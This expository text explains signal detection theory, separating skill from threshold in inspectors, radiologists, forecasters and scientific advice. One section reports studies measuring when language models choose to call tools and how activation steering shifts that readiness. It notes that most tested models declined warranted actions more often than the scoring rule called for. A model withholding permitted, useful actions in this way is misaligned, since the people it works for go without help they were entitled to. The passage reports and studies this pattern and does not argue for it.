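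The low-prevalence effect is robust and occurs even in trained radiologists and security officers. In an experiment with several kinds of target at once, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that the more common a target was, the less often people missed it and the faster they found it. Rewards reduced the effect, as expected if payoffs and base rates shift the same criterion. Adding extra known targets to a stream of breast scans did not improve sensitivity over having each scan screened twice. Researchers are still working out how much the effect depends on telling people when they have made a mistake, the subject of a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

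### Why the criterion moves too little

In the formula for β*, a base rate of three safe cases to one dangerous case has the same effect as a payoff that makes a correct "safe" worth three times a correct "danger". *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* notes that the two effects add on a logarithmic scale. An ideal observer therefore responds to both in the same way.

People do not behave as the theory says. In a series of experiments that began in the late 1990s, Maddox and Bohil asked people to sort items into two overlapping categories for points. People set the criterion close to the best place when the base rates were unequal, but moved it too little when the payoffs were unequal, even though the best place was the same in both cases.

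Maddox and Bohil's explanation is that people want to be right as well as to earn points. When only the base rates are unequal, the criterion that earns the most points also gives the most correct answers, but unequal payoffs make the two aims conflict. Suppose d′ is 1 in the equal-variance model, both categories are equally common, and correct answers earn 3 points for "safe" and 1 point for "danger", with nothing for errors. The criterion that earns the most points is then right about 61% of the time, while the most accurate criterion is right about 69% of the time.

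| Criterion | Points per trial | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| At the midpoint (c = 0) | 1.38 | 69% |
| Halfway to the best place (c = 0.55) | 1.52 | 67% |
| Best place (c = 1.10) | 1.55 | 61% |

Someone who goes halfway gives up only about 2% of the points and avoids most of the extra mistakes. The table also illustrates a second explanation, which Maddox and Bohil combined with the first. The reward curve is so flat near its peak that people get little sign they could do better. Flatness alone can't account for the difference between base rates and payoffs, because the curve has exactly the same shape when the payoffs are equal and the base rate is three to one.

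Ackermann and Landy (2015) tested whether distorted ideas of probability and money explain why people don't shift their criteria far enough. People had to say which of two places contained a target, while the probability of each place and the reward for a correct answer varied. They favoured the better place, but not by enough. The experimenters also used a separate set of gambles to measure how each person weighed probabilities and sums of money. Even after allowing for these weights, people's criteria were not optimal. A better predictor was how steeply a person's expected gain rose as the criterion moved away from the neutral midpoint. This is consistent with people starting at neutral and moving further when the gain from doing so is obvious.

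Another possibility is that people never finish learning where the criterion should be. Norton, Fleming and colleagues (2017), in *Suboptimal Criterion Learning in Static and Dynamic Environments*, had people sort tilted ellipses into two categories. In one version, people placed the dividing line before each ellipse appeared, which made the criterion visible. They kept moving it in response to the last few ellipses, even after long practice and even when the categories stayed the same. With unchanging categories, a learner who made full use of the evidence would have settled on one position.

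### What a wobbling criterion does to the numbers

A shifting criterion also distorts measurement. The formulas for d′ and c are accurate only if the criterion stays fixed while the experimenter counts hits and false alarms. If it varies randomly from trial to trial, that variation is counted as extra noise in the evidence, which lowers the measured d′. With a true d′ of 2, the measured d′ is 1.79 if the criterion's standard deviation is half that of the noise in the evidence, and 1.41 if the two are equal. An observer whose criterion became steadier could therefore seem to have become more sensitive.

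Wobble in the criterion can also look like under-adjustment. Suppose an observer's average criterion is optimal for the true d′ of 2. An experimenter who calculates the best criterion from the measured d′ of 1.41 will conclude that the observer has moved it only half as far as necessary. Some of the under-adjustment that researchers report may therefore come from wobble. Wobble would not explain why the same people respond less to payoffs than to base rates, unless payoffs also made their criterion wobble more.

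A related mistake is to treat every change in c as a change in bias. In *Adding noise can reduce response biases in addition to improving perceptual performance* (2025), people identified letters when one of two types appeared 80% of the time. A little visual noise could both improve their performance and reduce their bias against the rarer letters. But an unbiased observer's c should also shrink as the evidence improves. With an 80/20 split and equal payoffs, the best c falls from 1.39 to 0.69 when d′ rises from 1 to 2.

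### Seeing more or saying "yes" more

A change in the evidence can look like a change in the inspector's standards, as the faulty scanner example showed. Witt, Taylor, Sugovic and Wixted (2015) used the Müller-Lyer illusion to show that perception can change without changing d′. In this illusion, a line with outward-pointing fins looks longer than an equal line with inward-pointing ones. In simulations of an experiment in which people judge whether lines are long or short, the illusion changed c but not d′, because it made the long and short lines look longer by the same amount.

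The psychometric curve, which plots how often an observer gives one answer as the stimulus varies, has the same defect as signal detection measures. *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* (2025) notes that a sideways shift of the curve may come from a change in perception or in the decision, and that a single curve can't show which.

Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues (2023), in *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, avoided the problem by collecting a second kind of answer. People saw a line and either said whether it was shorter or longer than a reference line or reproduced its length. Reproducing the line shows how long it looked without requiring a choice between two answers that could pay differently. The Müller-Lyer illusion distorted both the judgements and the reproductions, while changes in base rates and payoffs distorted only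 the judgements. In this task, at least, people who had a reason to say "longer" said it more often even though the lines didn't look longer to them.

The experiment therefore supports the usual reading of c when the experimenter has changed only the payoffs or the base rate, but not for every change in c. The researchers also fitted a model in which evidence builds up over time until it reaches a boundary. The illusion and the rewards affected the model's parameters differently, but each pattern was meaningful only when compared with the other, so data from a single task could not have been used to tell perception from decision.

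Experts don't entirely agree about even a simple case. *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* (2026) describes a person in a dark room who reports more faint lights after an experimenter starts fining them for each miss. Hits and false alarms both go up. Two out of three consciousness researchers thought the person would not experience the light more often.

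### Language models deciding whether to act

A language model that can use software tools has to decide when to use one. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a typical request is to look up a flight's status, and the model should call the lookup tool. In other cases, it should not call a tool, because no available tool fits or the user has left out a necessary detail. Calling a tool is a hit when the request warrants it and a false alarm otherwise.

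On When2Call, a test of such decisions, the models gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini have almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate), at 65% and 64%. But gemma-2-9b, like inspector B, rarely calls a tool even when it should, while Phi-3.5-mini, like inspector A, calls one most of the time.

Dong and colleagues built a test called FlipAct, made up of 1,880 questions about everyday objects, to compare many models on one scale. One question describes a very dry room and asks whether using a humidifier is a wise choice. Another asks the same about a dangerously wet room. Each state is a whole number of steps from normal, and each tool moves it by up to three steps. A fixed rule scores the tool by how much closer to normal it would bring the room. The humidifier scores +2 in the dry room and −2 in the wet one, and the right answer is "Yes" whenever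 the score is above zero.

For each model they fitted the curve

P(Yes) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(score − τ)))

The slope, a, corresponds to d′, because a model that distinguishes good actions from bad ones changes its answer sharply as the score rises. The crossing point, τ, corresponds to the criterion, and a positive τ means the model answers "Yes" less often than the rule calls for.

Among 44 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, the slope generally rose with size within a family. In Qwen3, it rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. The criterion was less predictable. Two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10. Of the 21 models that answered without extended reasoning and whose criterion the fit estimated well, 18 had a positive criterion, meaning they were more cautious than a rule that treats every helpful action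 as worth taking. If needless actions did more harm than missed chances, a positive criterion might be correct.

One weakness of the fit is that the models didn't respond in proportion to the score. They answered "Yes" about equally often to an action worth +1, an action worth +3 and a slight overshoot worth nothing. In 9 of the 21 models, the share of "Yes" answers never reached one half, so τ for them is the point where the fitted curve would cross one half, not a crossing seen in the data. Dong and colleagues therefore rely only on the sign and rank of τ.

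The criterion also didn't carry over from one test to another. Models with a higher slope on FlipAct generally had a higher d′ on three of four other tests of when to act. But τ on FlipAct was unrelated to c on three of the four, and the correlation on the fourth depended on three models. The criterion also varied with the choices available. JEV, a model that returns a probability instead of text, had a c of −1.15 on When2Call when it judged a statement about acting, but +0.02 when it could choose between calling a tool, asking a question and declining. A model doesn't seem to have one general readiness to act that a single test can measure.

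### Moving a model's criterion

Dong and colleagues changed the models themselves, rather than the incentives as in the experiments on people. They used a technique called activation steering, in which they found a pattern in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that accompanied its own "Yes" answers, then added more of that pattern while the model worked. On When2Call, steering moved all five models they tested towards acting. However, on one model the shift was no bigger than a random pattern produced, and on another it didn't hold up when they chose the steering strength on half the examples and measured the shift on the rest. Mistral-Small called a tool in 55% of cases, up from 37%, while its c fell from +0.39 to −0.13 and its accuracy dropped by about 3 points.

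They then trained four models to imitate their own steered copies, which made the shift permanent. The following results are for FlipAct questions that the models had not trained on.

| Model | Slope a before | After | Criterion τ before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | +2.33 | −2.11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | +1.88 | +0.86 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36 | 0.35 | +2.17 | +0.30 |
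| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | +3.47 | +0.19 |

The criterion moved a lot in three of the four models and moderately in the fourth. None of the changes in slope was statistically significant, but this does not show that the slope stayed the same. A stricter test ruled out a change larger than 0.12 for Qwen3.5-9B and gemma-3-12b but was inconclusive for the other two. Dong and colleagues had also chosen a steering strength that kept the slope and d′ close to their original values, so some of the stability resulted from that choice.

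The results are clearer on other tests because they allow a measure that doesn't depend on the criterion. On five of them, Dong and colleagues calculated the AUC from the probabilities that the models gave to each answer, and for every model it stayed within 0.02 of its earlier value. The single-pair d′ was much less stable. On QuestBench, which asks whether a problem contains enough information to solve it, d′ for Qwen3-8B rose by 0.72 while its AUC fell by 0.012. Someone who looked only at d′ would therefore wrongly conclude that the training had made the model considerably better at this task.

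Unequal spreads like those Swets found in people explain the discrepancy. The model's ROC curve on QuestBench has a slope of 1.42, and the model's criterion moved by 1.99. Moving that far along a line with that slope raises z(H) − z(F) by 0.69 with no change in discrimination, which accounts for nearly all of the apparent gain.

It is also less clear what the training changed than the word "criterion" suggests. Dong and colleagues reversed the question, asking for instance "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that "No" now meant acting. A model that had become readier to act should have said "No" more often. On all four models, most of the shift was towards "Yes" instead, so the training had mainly produced a bias towards that word. Part of the shift went beyond this bias, at least in the two models they checked. On two tests where "Yes" is not a possible answer, these models moved further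 towards acting than copies that had learned only to favour "Yes".

By contrast, training the four models on the correct answers raised the slope by about 60% in Qwen3.5-9B and roughly doubled it or better in the other three. It also brought τ near zero and increased accuracy by 17 to 24 points. The improvement in discrimination did not extend to other tests. The researchers could shift the criterion and mostly preserve discrimination, but when they improved discrimination, the criterion moved too, which suggests that only the criterion can be changed separately.

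### Making a model "afraid" of damaged buildings

Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, applied steering to a decision about physical danger. After an earthquake, inspectors mark buildings green (safe to use), yellow (restricted) or red (unsafe). Zhou used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text, to assign these colours from photographs. The model first writes a structured description of the damage, then chooses a colour using that description, similar past cases and written rules.

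The test had 65 buildings, of which 37 were unsafe. The model marked 10 of those red, a hit rate of 27%, and never marked a safer building red. Zhou suspected that the model's criterion for marking a building red was too strict, and drew on several psychology studies that link fear to higher estimates of risk. The evidence in people is mixed, and a recent large experiment found no significant effect of unrelated emotions on risk preferences. Zhou used photographs of frightening and neutral scenes, excluding images of damaged buildings, to extract a pattern of activations associated with fear, then added it to the model's activations while the model assessed the buildings.

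| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 27% | 0% | 1.52 | +1.35 |
| Towards fear | 76% | 36% | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Away from fear | 0% | 0% | −0.11 | +2.17 |

A random pattern of the same size raised the hit rate by only 5 percentage points, and a pattern associated with happiness raised it by 3. Neither change was statistically significant, so the fear pattern had its own effect. The model clearly became more ready to mark buildings red.

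According to these figures, d′ fell by 0.49 instead of staying constant. But the starting value is very uncertain, because it depends on a false-alarm rate of zero among 28 buildings. Zhou applied the usual correction and counted half a false alarm. If the unsteered model had wrongly marked one building red, the same calculation would have given a starting d′ of 1.03, and d′ would not have fallen. The negative d′ in the last row means even less, because when a model never marks a building red, its answers don't show whether it can tell red buildings from others.

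Steering looks better when compared at similar criteria. Zhou took the unsteered model's probabilities and lowered the cutoff until the model marked 38 buildings red, the same number as under fear steering. This gave a d′ of 0.53, half the steered model's value. The lowered cutoff produced 25 hits and 13 false alarms, while steering produced 28 and 10. Zhou concludes that steering moves the criterion with less loss of discrimination. A difference of three buildings is too small to establish that, and the earlier comparison is also too weak to establish that steering causes a loss.

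Zhou also goes too far in claiming that the original problem was not one of perception. Zhou gave the second stage accurate descriptions of the buildings in place of the model's own. That change alone more than doubled the hit rate, with 23 of the 37 unsafe buildings marked red and still no false alarms.

Zhou could use the two-stage design to locate the source of the shift, which can't be identified from c. Steering only the first stage raised the hit rate by 46 points, or 94% of the full effect. Steering only the second stage, with the descriptions and rules held fixed, raised it by 3 points. Fear therefore acted mainly by changing the descriptions, and had little effect on how the model turned a given description into a colour. The descriptions did not simply become more severe, since steering away from fear also raised their average severity but eliminated red marks. Zhou describes the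 intervention as moving the decision criterion, but it worked less like a payoff, which changes a person's answer without changing their experience, and more like the Müller-Lyer illusion.

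## Can a track record show whether experts differ in skill or in threshold?

An experimenter can change an observer's payoffs and see how the observer's responses change. For working experts, we usually have only a record of what they said about past cases and how those cases turned out. Suppose one radiologist calls back twice as many patients for further tests as a colleague does. She may be applying a lower threshold to equally good evidence, or she may be worse at reading images. A guideline could change her threshold, but improving her reading would take training or better equipment.

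Plotting all the experts on one ROC graph shows whether they differ in skill or in threshold. If they differ only in threshold, they lie on a single curve, as inspectors A and B do, and whoever catches more of the dangerous cases also raises more false alarms. Differences in skill put experts on different curves, so one may catch more dangerous cases than another while raising fewer false alarms.

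### What the record has to contain

The record must include the outcome of every case, even those the expert dismissed, and these outcomes can be hard to establish. Swets and colleagues point out that in cancer diagnosis, pathologists mostly examine tissue from patients whose scans looked suspicious, while other patients are often judged healthy only because they went years without symptoms. If researchers also use the scan to help decide who had cancer, it will look more accurate than it is, because they are partly scoring it against itself.

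The experts' cases must also be comparable. Swets and colleagues describe a mammogram experiment in which six radiologists had an AUC of only 0.60 on the 56 hardest of 146 cases, and a higher AUC on the full set. A specialist who receives the hardest cases could therefore look less skilled than a generalist who receives easy ones.

The track record must include many dangerous cases and many safe ones. An expert with a true hit rate of 80% who sees 20 dangerous cases will catch between 12 and 19 of them about 98% of the time, so two equally good experts can easily end up with hit rates of 65% and 90%. If only one case in a hundred is dangerous, it takes about 2,000 cases to find 20 dangerous ones.

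Finally, one hit rate and one false-alarm rate per expert may not be enough, because which expert looks more skilled can depend on the shape of their curves. The earlier mammogram example had two pairs of rates, 80% hits with 20% false alarms and 95% hits with 50% false alarms. If these belonged to two different radiologists, both with the standard curve, their AUCs would be 0.883 and 0.878, practically a tie. But if their curves had a slope of 0.7, close to what Swets found for most of the people watching for flashes of light, the AUCs would be 0.879 and 0.911, and the second radiologist would be better. Confidence ratings avoid this problem because they give several points per expert. The Air Force technicians who looked for cracks gave only yes-or-no answers, so each has a single point.

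A single point for each expert is sometimes enough to show a difference in skill, whatever the shape of the curve. If one expert has a higher hit rate and a lower false-alarm rate than another, no rising curve can pass through both points. A difference in skill can also show when the less skilled expert has the higher hit rate, because anyone can raise more alarms by guessing. An expert with 80% hits and 20% false alarms could flag half of the remaining cases at random, which would give 90% hits and 60% false alarms. A second expert with 85% hits and 60% false alarms does worse than that, so a lower threshold can't be the whole explanation.

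### Do mammogram readers differ in accuracy or in threshold?

Mammography suits this test because many radiologists can read the same films. *Variability of Radiologists' Mammographic Interpretations and Recommendations for Management* (Elmore, Howard, Wells and colleagues, 1994) studied ten readers and reported that radiologists can differ, sometimes substantially, in how they interpret mammograms and what they recommend. With ten readers per film, someone is likely to dissent, so the researchers regarded pairwise comparisons as a more conservative measure of disagreement.

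The following year, D'Orsi and Swets asked whether such variation comes from thresholds or from accuracy. A measure of disagreement can't answer this, because two readers will disagree if they differ in either one. For example, a reader with a stricter threshold will disagree with an equally accurate reader about borderline films.

We have good reason to expect experts' thresholds to differ. According to an appendix on ROC analysis from the National Academies, radiologists adjust their thresholds to the patient's known risk, to signs or symptoms, and to the likelihood of being sued for a missed cancer. The patient's risk and symptoms change only the prior, but fear of a lawsuit changes the radiologist's payoffs and so lowers p*.

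Accuracy varies too. Swets and colleagues describe an experiment in which general radiologists from community hospitals judged whether abnormalities on 118 mammograms were malignant. They used a five-step scale, so the experimenters could draw full ROC curves. Reading in their usual way, the radiologists had an AUC of 0.81. Months later they read the same films again, rating a checklist of visual features that specialists had helped to choose. A formula turned those ratings into a probability of cancer, which the radiologists saw before giving their own judgement. Their AUC rose to 0.87. With false alarms held at 20%, the hit rate rose from 67% to 80%, a gain that a change of threshold could not have produced.

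Specialists using the checklist also reached 0.87. They read different films, so the comparison between the two groups is imperfect, but the experiment shows that ordinary readers were missing information in the films.

Studies that report only one kind of error can't show whether experts differ in skill or in threshold. *Community radiologists vary widely in how they interpret the same screening mammograms*, a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a later study by Elmore and her colleagues of how 24 community radiologists had read 8,734 mammograms. Younger, more recently trained radiologists had two to four times as many false positives as older ones. They may have been worse at reading mammograms, like suitcase inspector C, or just more willing to raise the alarm, like inspector A.

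### Pneumonia in American veterans' hospitals

A much larger record exists for pneumonia. It covers 4.7 million chest X-rays from the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration, which 3,199 radiologists read between 1999 and 2015. Researchers have often assumed that doctors, judges and other decision-makers differ only in their preferences, meaning how they weigh one kind of error against the other. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) used the X-ray record to test this assumption.

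The radiologists all read different X-rays, so the comparison depends on how patients were assigned to them. Usually the X-ray went to whoever was on call, so among patients who came to the same place at similar times, the choice of radiologist should be close to random. Chan and colleagues checked this with a long list of patient characteristics, such as age, temperature and previous illnesses. These strongly predicted whether a patient would be diagnosed with pneumonia but barely predicted which radiologist the patient would get. Chan and colleagues also repeated the main analysis at 44 of the 104 sites, which they had picked because patients' ages were balanced across radiologists. At these sites, the patients of different radiologists were even more alike.

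Establishing outcomes was a bigger difficulty. Patients diagnosed with pneumonia normally got antibiotics, and afterwards it was often impossible to tell whether they had had it, so false alarms could not be observed. Chan and colleagues could roughly identify misses by counting patients who went home without a diagnosis and were then diagnosed with pneumonia on a second visit within ten days.

Even when one of the two kinds of error is hidden, the record can show whether the radiologists share one curve. If they do, a lenient radiologist who sees the same mix of patients as a strict one will diagnose some extra people. Each of them either has pneumonia, which means one fewer miss, or doesn't, which leaves the number of misses unchanged. So if the lenient radiologist's diagnosis rate is one percentage point higher, the miss rate must be the same or up to one point lower.

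In the hospitals, the miss rate was about 0.29 points higher for each extra percentage point in the diagnosis rate, and 0.34 points higher at the 44 better-balanced sites. Chan and colleagues tried 1,024 combinations of patient characteristics as controls, and none brought the figure close to zero. If the radiologists differed only in threshold, this result would mean that diagnosing and treating pneumonia makes people more likely to return with untreated pneumonia. The sensible explanation is that the radiologists who diagnosed most often were, on the whole, reading the X-rays less accurately.

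Chan and colleagues had to assume a shape for the curves to estimate how much skill and preferences each contributed, because each radiologist provided only one point. They assumed that evidence is normally distributed and that radiologists know how good they are and choose their thresholds accordingly. On average, a miss counted 6.71 times as much as a false alarm, so p* was 13%. Most radiologists were close to this figure. One at the 10th percentile for the relative weight of a miss would act at 15%, and one at the 90th at 11%.

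Giving every radiologist the same skill in the model reduced the variation in how often they diagnosed pneumonia by 39% and the variation in how often they missed it by 78%. Giving them all the same preferences reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on miss rates.

These percentages are less secure than the finding that the radiologists don't all share one ROC curve, because they depend on the model. When Chan and colleagues placed each radiologist on the ROC graph, using an estimate that 5.1% of the relevant patients had pneumonia, 597 radiologists had hit rates above 100%, which the researchers had to cut back to 100%. "Skill" in this study also covers effort and how well a radiologist passes on findings, since the doctor who ordered the X-ray shared in the diagnosis. "Preferences" would include a radiologist's mistaken belief about his or her own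 accuracy, which can shift the threshold just as a greater fear of misses can.

### When one guideline for everyone does harm

If radiologists differed only in their preferences, a hospital could reduce its losses by making them all use the best threshold. But if they differ in skill, the best threshold varies between them.

In an example using the standard model, two radiologists see similar patients, 5.1% of whom have pneumonia, and both treat a miss as 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm. The first has a d′ of 3 and the second a d′ of 2, and each uses the best criterion for their d′. An administrator notices that the second radiologist diagnoses pneumonia more often and orders them to lower their rate to match the first's.

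| Per 10,000 patients | Diagnoses | Hits | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More skilled (d′ = 3) | 759 | 447 | 312 | 63 |
| Less skilled (d′ = 2) | 973 | 351 | 622 | 159 |
| Less skilled, after the order | 759 | 319 | 440 | 191 |

Before the order, the less skilled radiologist diagnoses more patients but also misses more sick ones, which is the pattern in the veterans' hospitals. Both radiologists act when the probability of disease reaches 13%, and neither is unusually cautious. The less skilled one reaches that probability with more healthy patients because the evidence is less clear. The order prevents 182 false alarms but adds 32 misses, which count as much as 215 false alarms, so patients are worse off.

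Chan and colleagues found the same thing when they simulated a fixed threshold for all radiologists. Even the best fixed threshold did more harm than leaving the radiologists alone, with fewer false alarms but more misses. A planner who wrongly believed the radiologists were equally skilled would have expected it to bring a modest improvement. Setting each radiologist's threshold according to skill helped a little.

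Raising skill helped much more. In one simulation, having pairs of radiologists pool their evidence closed 35% of the gap between current practice and perfect diagnosis. That figure is an upper limit because it depends on the two making independent errors, and colleagues looking at the same image will sometimes misread the same shadow.

The harm from a uniform rule depends on the values it is based on. If the radiologists' preferences were far from what patients or the public wanted, correcting those preferences could be worth more than a modest improvement in skill. Chan and colleagues found this in their simulations, but only when the planner weighed the harm of misses against that of false alarms very differently from the radiologists.

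### Forecasters who state probabilities

A forecaster who gives a probability, unlike a radiologist who says yes or no, states the strength of the judgement as a number, which can be checked for both discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is whether the forecaster gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Calibration is whether, for example, events that the forecaster calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. As with other ratings, only the order of the forecasts affects the AUC, so it measures discrimination but not calibration. Changing the forecasts without changing their order also leaves d′ the same, if the cutoff between "yes" and "no" moves along with them.

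Suppose three forecasters, Ana, Ben and Cara, each answer the same 100 questions about whether some event will happen within a year. Twenty of the events happen. Ana and Ben sort the questions into the same three groups, but Ben assigns different probabilities to the groups than Ana does. Cara gives the same answer to every question.

| | Group 1: 2 of 50 happen | Group 2: 6 of 30 happen | Group 3: 12 of 20 happen | Average forecast | AUC |
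|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.825 |
| Ana, with every forecast halved | 2% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 0.825 |
| Ben | 40% | 70% | 90% | 59% | 0.825 |
| Cara | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.5 |

Pairing each of the 20 events that happened with each of the 80 that didn't gives 1,600 pairs. In Ana's forecasts, the event that happened has the higher number in 1,152 pairs, and the two events tie in 336. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of (1,152 + 168)/1,600, or 0.825. Halving her forecasts or replacing them with Ben's changes none of these comparisons. A line between groups 1 and 2 gives both forecasters a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, so they have the same d′ of 1.53.

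Ben is exactly as good as Ana at telling which events will happen, but his average forecast is nearly three times hers. He is badly calibrated, since the events he calls 70% likely happen only 20% of the time. Cara is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing about any particular question.

The Brier score, the most common score for probability forecasts, mixes the two qualities much as the percentage of correct answers mixes skill with threshold. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0, so lower is better. Ana scores 0.115, Cara 0.160 and Ben 0.273. By this score alone, Ben is worse than Cara, who gives every question the same probability. But anyone with Ben's record could convert his 40%, 70% and 90% to 4%, 20% and 60% and get Ana's forecasts. Cara's forecasts can't be converted into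 Ana's because they don't distinguish one question from another.

These numbers don't show when a forecaster would act, so the record must also include decisions. If Ana takes precautions against the events in groups 2 and 3 but not those in group 1, her p* is between 4% and 20%. If Ben takes precautions against the same events, he will say that his threshold is between 40% and 70%. Their precautions are identical, but someone who heard only their stated thresholds would think that Ben needs far more convincing before he acts.

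Researchers can also study thresholds by giving people a fixed probability and asking what they would do. Swets and colleagues cite a 1980s survey of medical directors at AIDS counselling and testing centres. A quarter would start discussing reduced life expectancy with a patient whose probability of infection was above 15%, but half would do so only if it was at least 95%. Similarly, 43% of the directors would advise a patient against pregnancy if the probability was above 15%, while another 30% would do so only if it was at least 95%. The directors were responding to the same stated probabilities, so these differences come from what they thought each probability justified.

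Someone who puts the chance of a disaster at 70% could therefore be an excellent judge with strong evidence, someone like Ben, whose 70% should be read as 20%, or someone like Cara, but with a higher number for every question. The 70% also doesn't show whether the person would act at 5% or only at 95%. Tournaments on short-range questions can supply the missing record of forecasts and outcomes, but not for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

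## Should forecasters leave the threshold to those who decide?

Because the probability of a danger and the threshold p* are separate numbers, different people could supply them. A forecaster would say how likely the danger is, and a minister, hospital or company would decide how likely it must be before they act. This would keep the forecaster's values out of the forecast and make those who decide responsible for the threshold. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether experts can work this way. More recently, forecasters and risk analysts have had much the same argument about pandemics and wars.

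### Can an expert report a probability and stop there?

In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas describes how philosophers tried to keep science above the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s. They separated the discovery of a hypothesis from its justification, and held that justification should rest only on reason and evidence.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that values enter into justification too. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work, but evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. A scientist who accepts one has therefore judged the evidence strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. In the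 terms of signal detection theory, accepting a hypothesis requires a threshold, p*, that depends on the payoffs.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. As Kaivanto and Steel summarise his view, scientists should only report how probable each hypothesis is, given the evidence. This is appealing in the case of the HIV tests, because a laboratory that reports a probability lets blood banks and clinics each apply their own threshold, rather than applying one threshold to both by reporting only "positive".

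Rudner had anticipated this reply. He answered that a scientist who settles on a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, which still requires deciding that the evidence for that figure is good enough.

This answer is only partly convincing. A forecaster can be 20% confident that an event will happen without accepting a second hypothesis about her own confidence, but she chooses to publish a figure. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, relying partly on this difference between private and public decisions. Suppose an adviser can't decide between 5% and 15%, and knows that the minister will act at 10%. Her choice of figure then determines what the minister does, so she can hardly ignore the consequences of getting it wrong.

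Gregor Betz suggested in 2013 that scientists can avoid such choices by stating their uncertainty in full. The adviser could report a range of 5% to 40%, which she can defend without deciding how much certainty is enough. An official with a p* of 2% or 50% would know what to do, but one with a p* of 10% would not. A narrower range might help that official, but it would be more likely to be wrong, and the adviser would again have to decide how much risk of error to accept.

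Douglas finds value judgements much earlier in the research. According to Kaivanto and Steel, she includes decisions about whether to record a tumour as malignant and whether to assume that a chemical is harmless below some dose. A scientist makes these decisions before calculating any probability, so reporting the probability instead of a verdict doesn't remove them. A pathologist who records every doubtful tumour as malignant changes the evidence everyone else relies on, much like the faulty scanner that made every suitcase look denser.

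Jeffrey's proposal therefore removes the most important value judgement, the choice of p*, from the forecast but leaves some smaller ones. Forecasters can at least state those, so that someone with different values can redo the calculation.

### Inferring values from a threshold

Kaivanto and Steel complain that philosophers on both sides of this debate have neglected base rates. Rudner's rule that the required certainty depends on the seriousness of a mistake is correct for p*, but the criterion also depends on the base rate, as the tuberculosis clinics showed. Douglas's book on values in science mentions prior probabilities only in a footnote, where she doubts that Bayesian methods help when people dispute the priors. Kaivanto and Steel's examples are mostly diseases and other things that researchers can count, and Douglas's doubt is more serious where no such counts exist.

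They also use the formula for β* in reverse, to find the values that would justify an existing threshold. If the threshold is the best one, then

a/b = β × P(danger)/P(safe)

Even a conventional threshold, such as 5% significance, implies a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false positive, and that judgement differs between strong and weak studies. In a field with six false hypotheses for every true one, a study with a d′ of 2 that uses the 5% threshold has a β of 3.63, which is best for someone who thinks a miss is about 1.7 times as bad as a false positive. For a study with a d′ of 0.2, the same threshold gives a β of only 1.36, which is best for someone who thinks a miss is 4.4 times as bad.

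Kaivanto and Steel's calculation shows only what someone would have to believe to defend using 5%. They don't claim that researchers hold these values. People may use 5% out of habit or convenience.

The formula also bears on a dispute about which consequences scientists should consider. Douglas argues that they must consider the harm their mistakes might do, and other philosophers have asked whether the benefits of being right should count too. Since b is the loss from a miss minus the loss from a hit, it already includes the benefit of a correct alarm, and leaving that benefit out would give the wrong value for b.

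### Better forecasts or more caution?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent years trying to improve forecasters' probabilities. His research programme competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, with questions on topics such as bond yields and naval clashes. To avoid hopeless or trivial questions, the organisers chose events that experts gave a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers report in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the programme's average Brier scores on more than 400 questions were 25% to 70% lower (better) than those of its rivals, which included a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information. The programme's top performers, mostly generalists, are known as superforecasters.

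Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, thinks such tournaments are the wrong way to study disasters. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) called superforecasting a "masquerade" and argued that anyone interested in disasters should use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for the largest values a quantity can take. Writing about COVID-19, they objected to scientists who wanted more reliable data before acting. For threats that multiply and endanger a whole society, they demanded "evidence of no harm" instead of evidence of harm.

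Tetlock and his co-authors replied in 2022 that the two programmes are complementary, and used ROC curves to explain why. They drew one hypothetical curve for superforecasters, with a d′ of 1.0, and another for regular forecasters, with a d′ of 0.5. Both values roughly match earlier tournament results.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate, superforecasters (d′ = 1.0) | False-alarm rate, regular forecasters (d′ = 0.5) |
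|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

(The standard formula gives 69% where they have 67%, and one point more in each cell of the last row.)

Better forecasting raises the ROC curve, and greater precaution moves the decision-maker along it. Tetlock and colleagues describe superforecasting as value-neutral for this reason. In their view, analysts should make accurate forecasts and policymakers should decide when to sound the alarm. Jeffrey wanted a similar arrangement for science.

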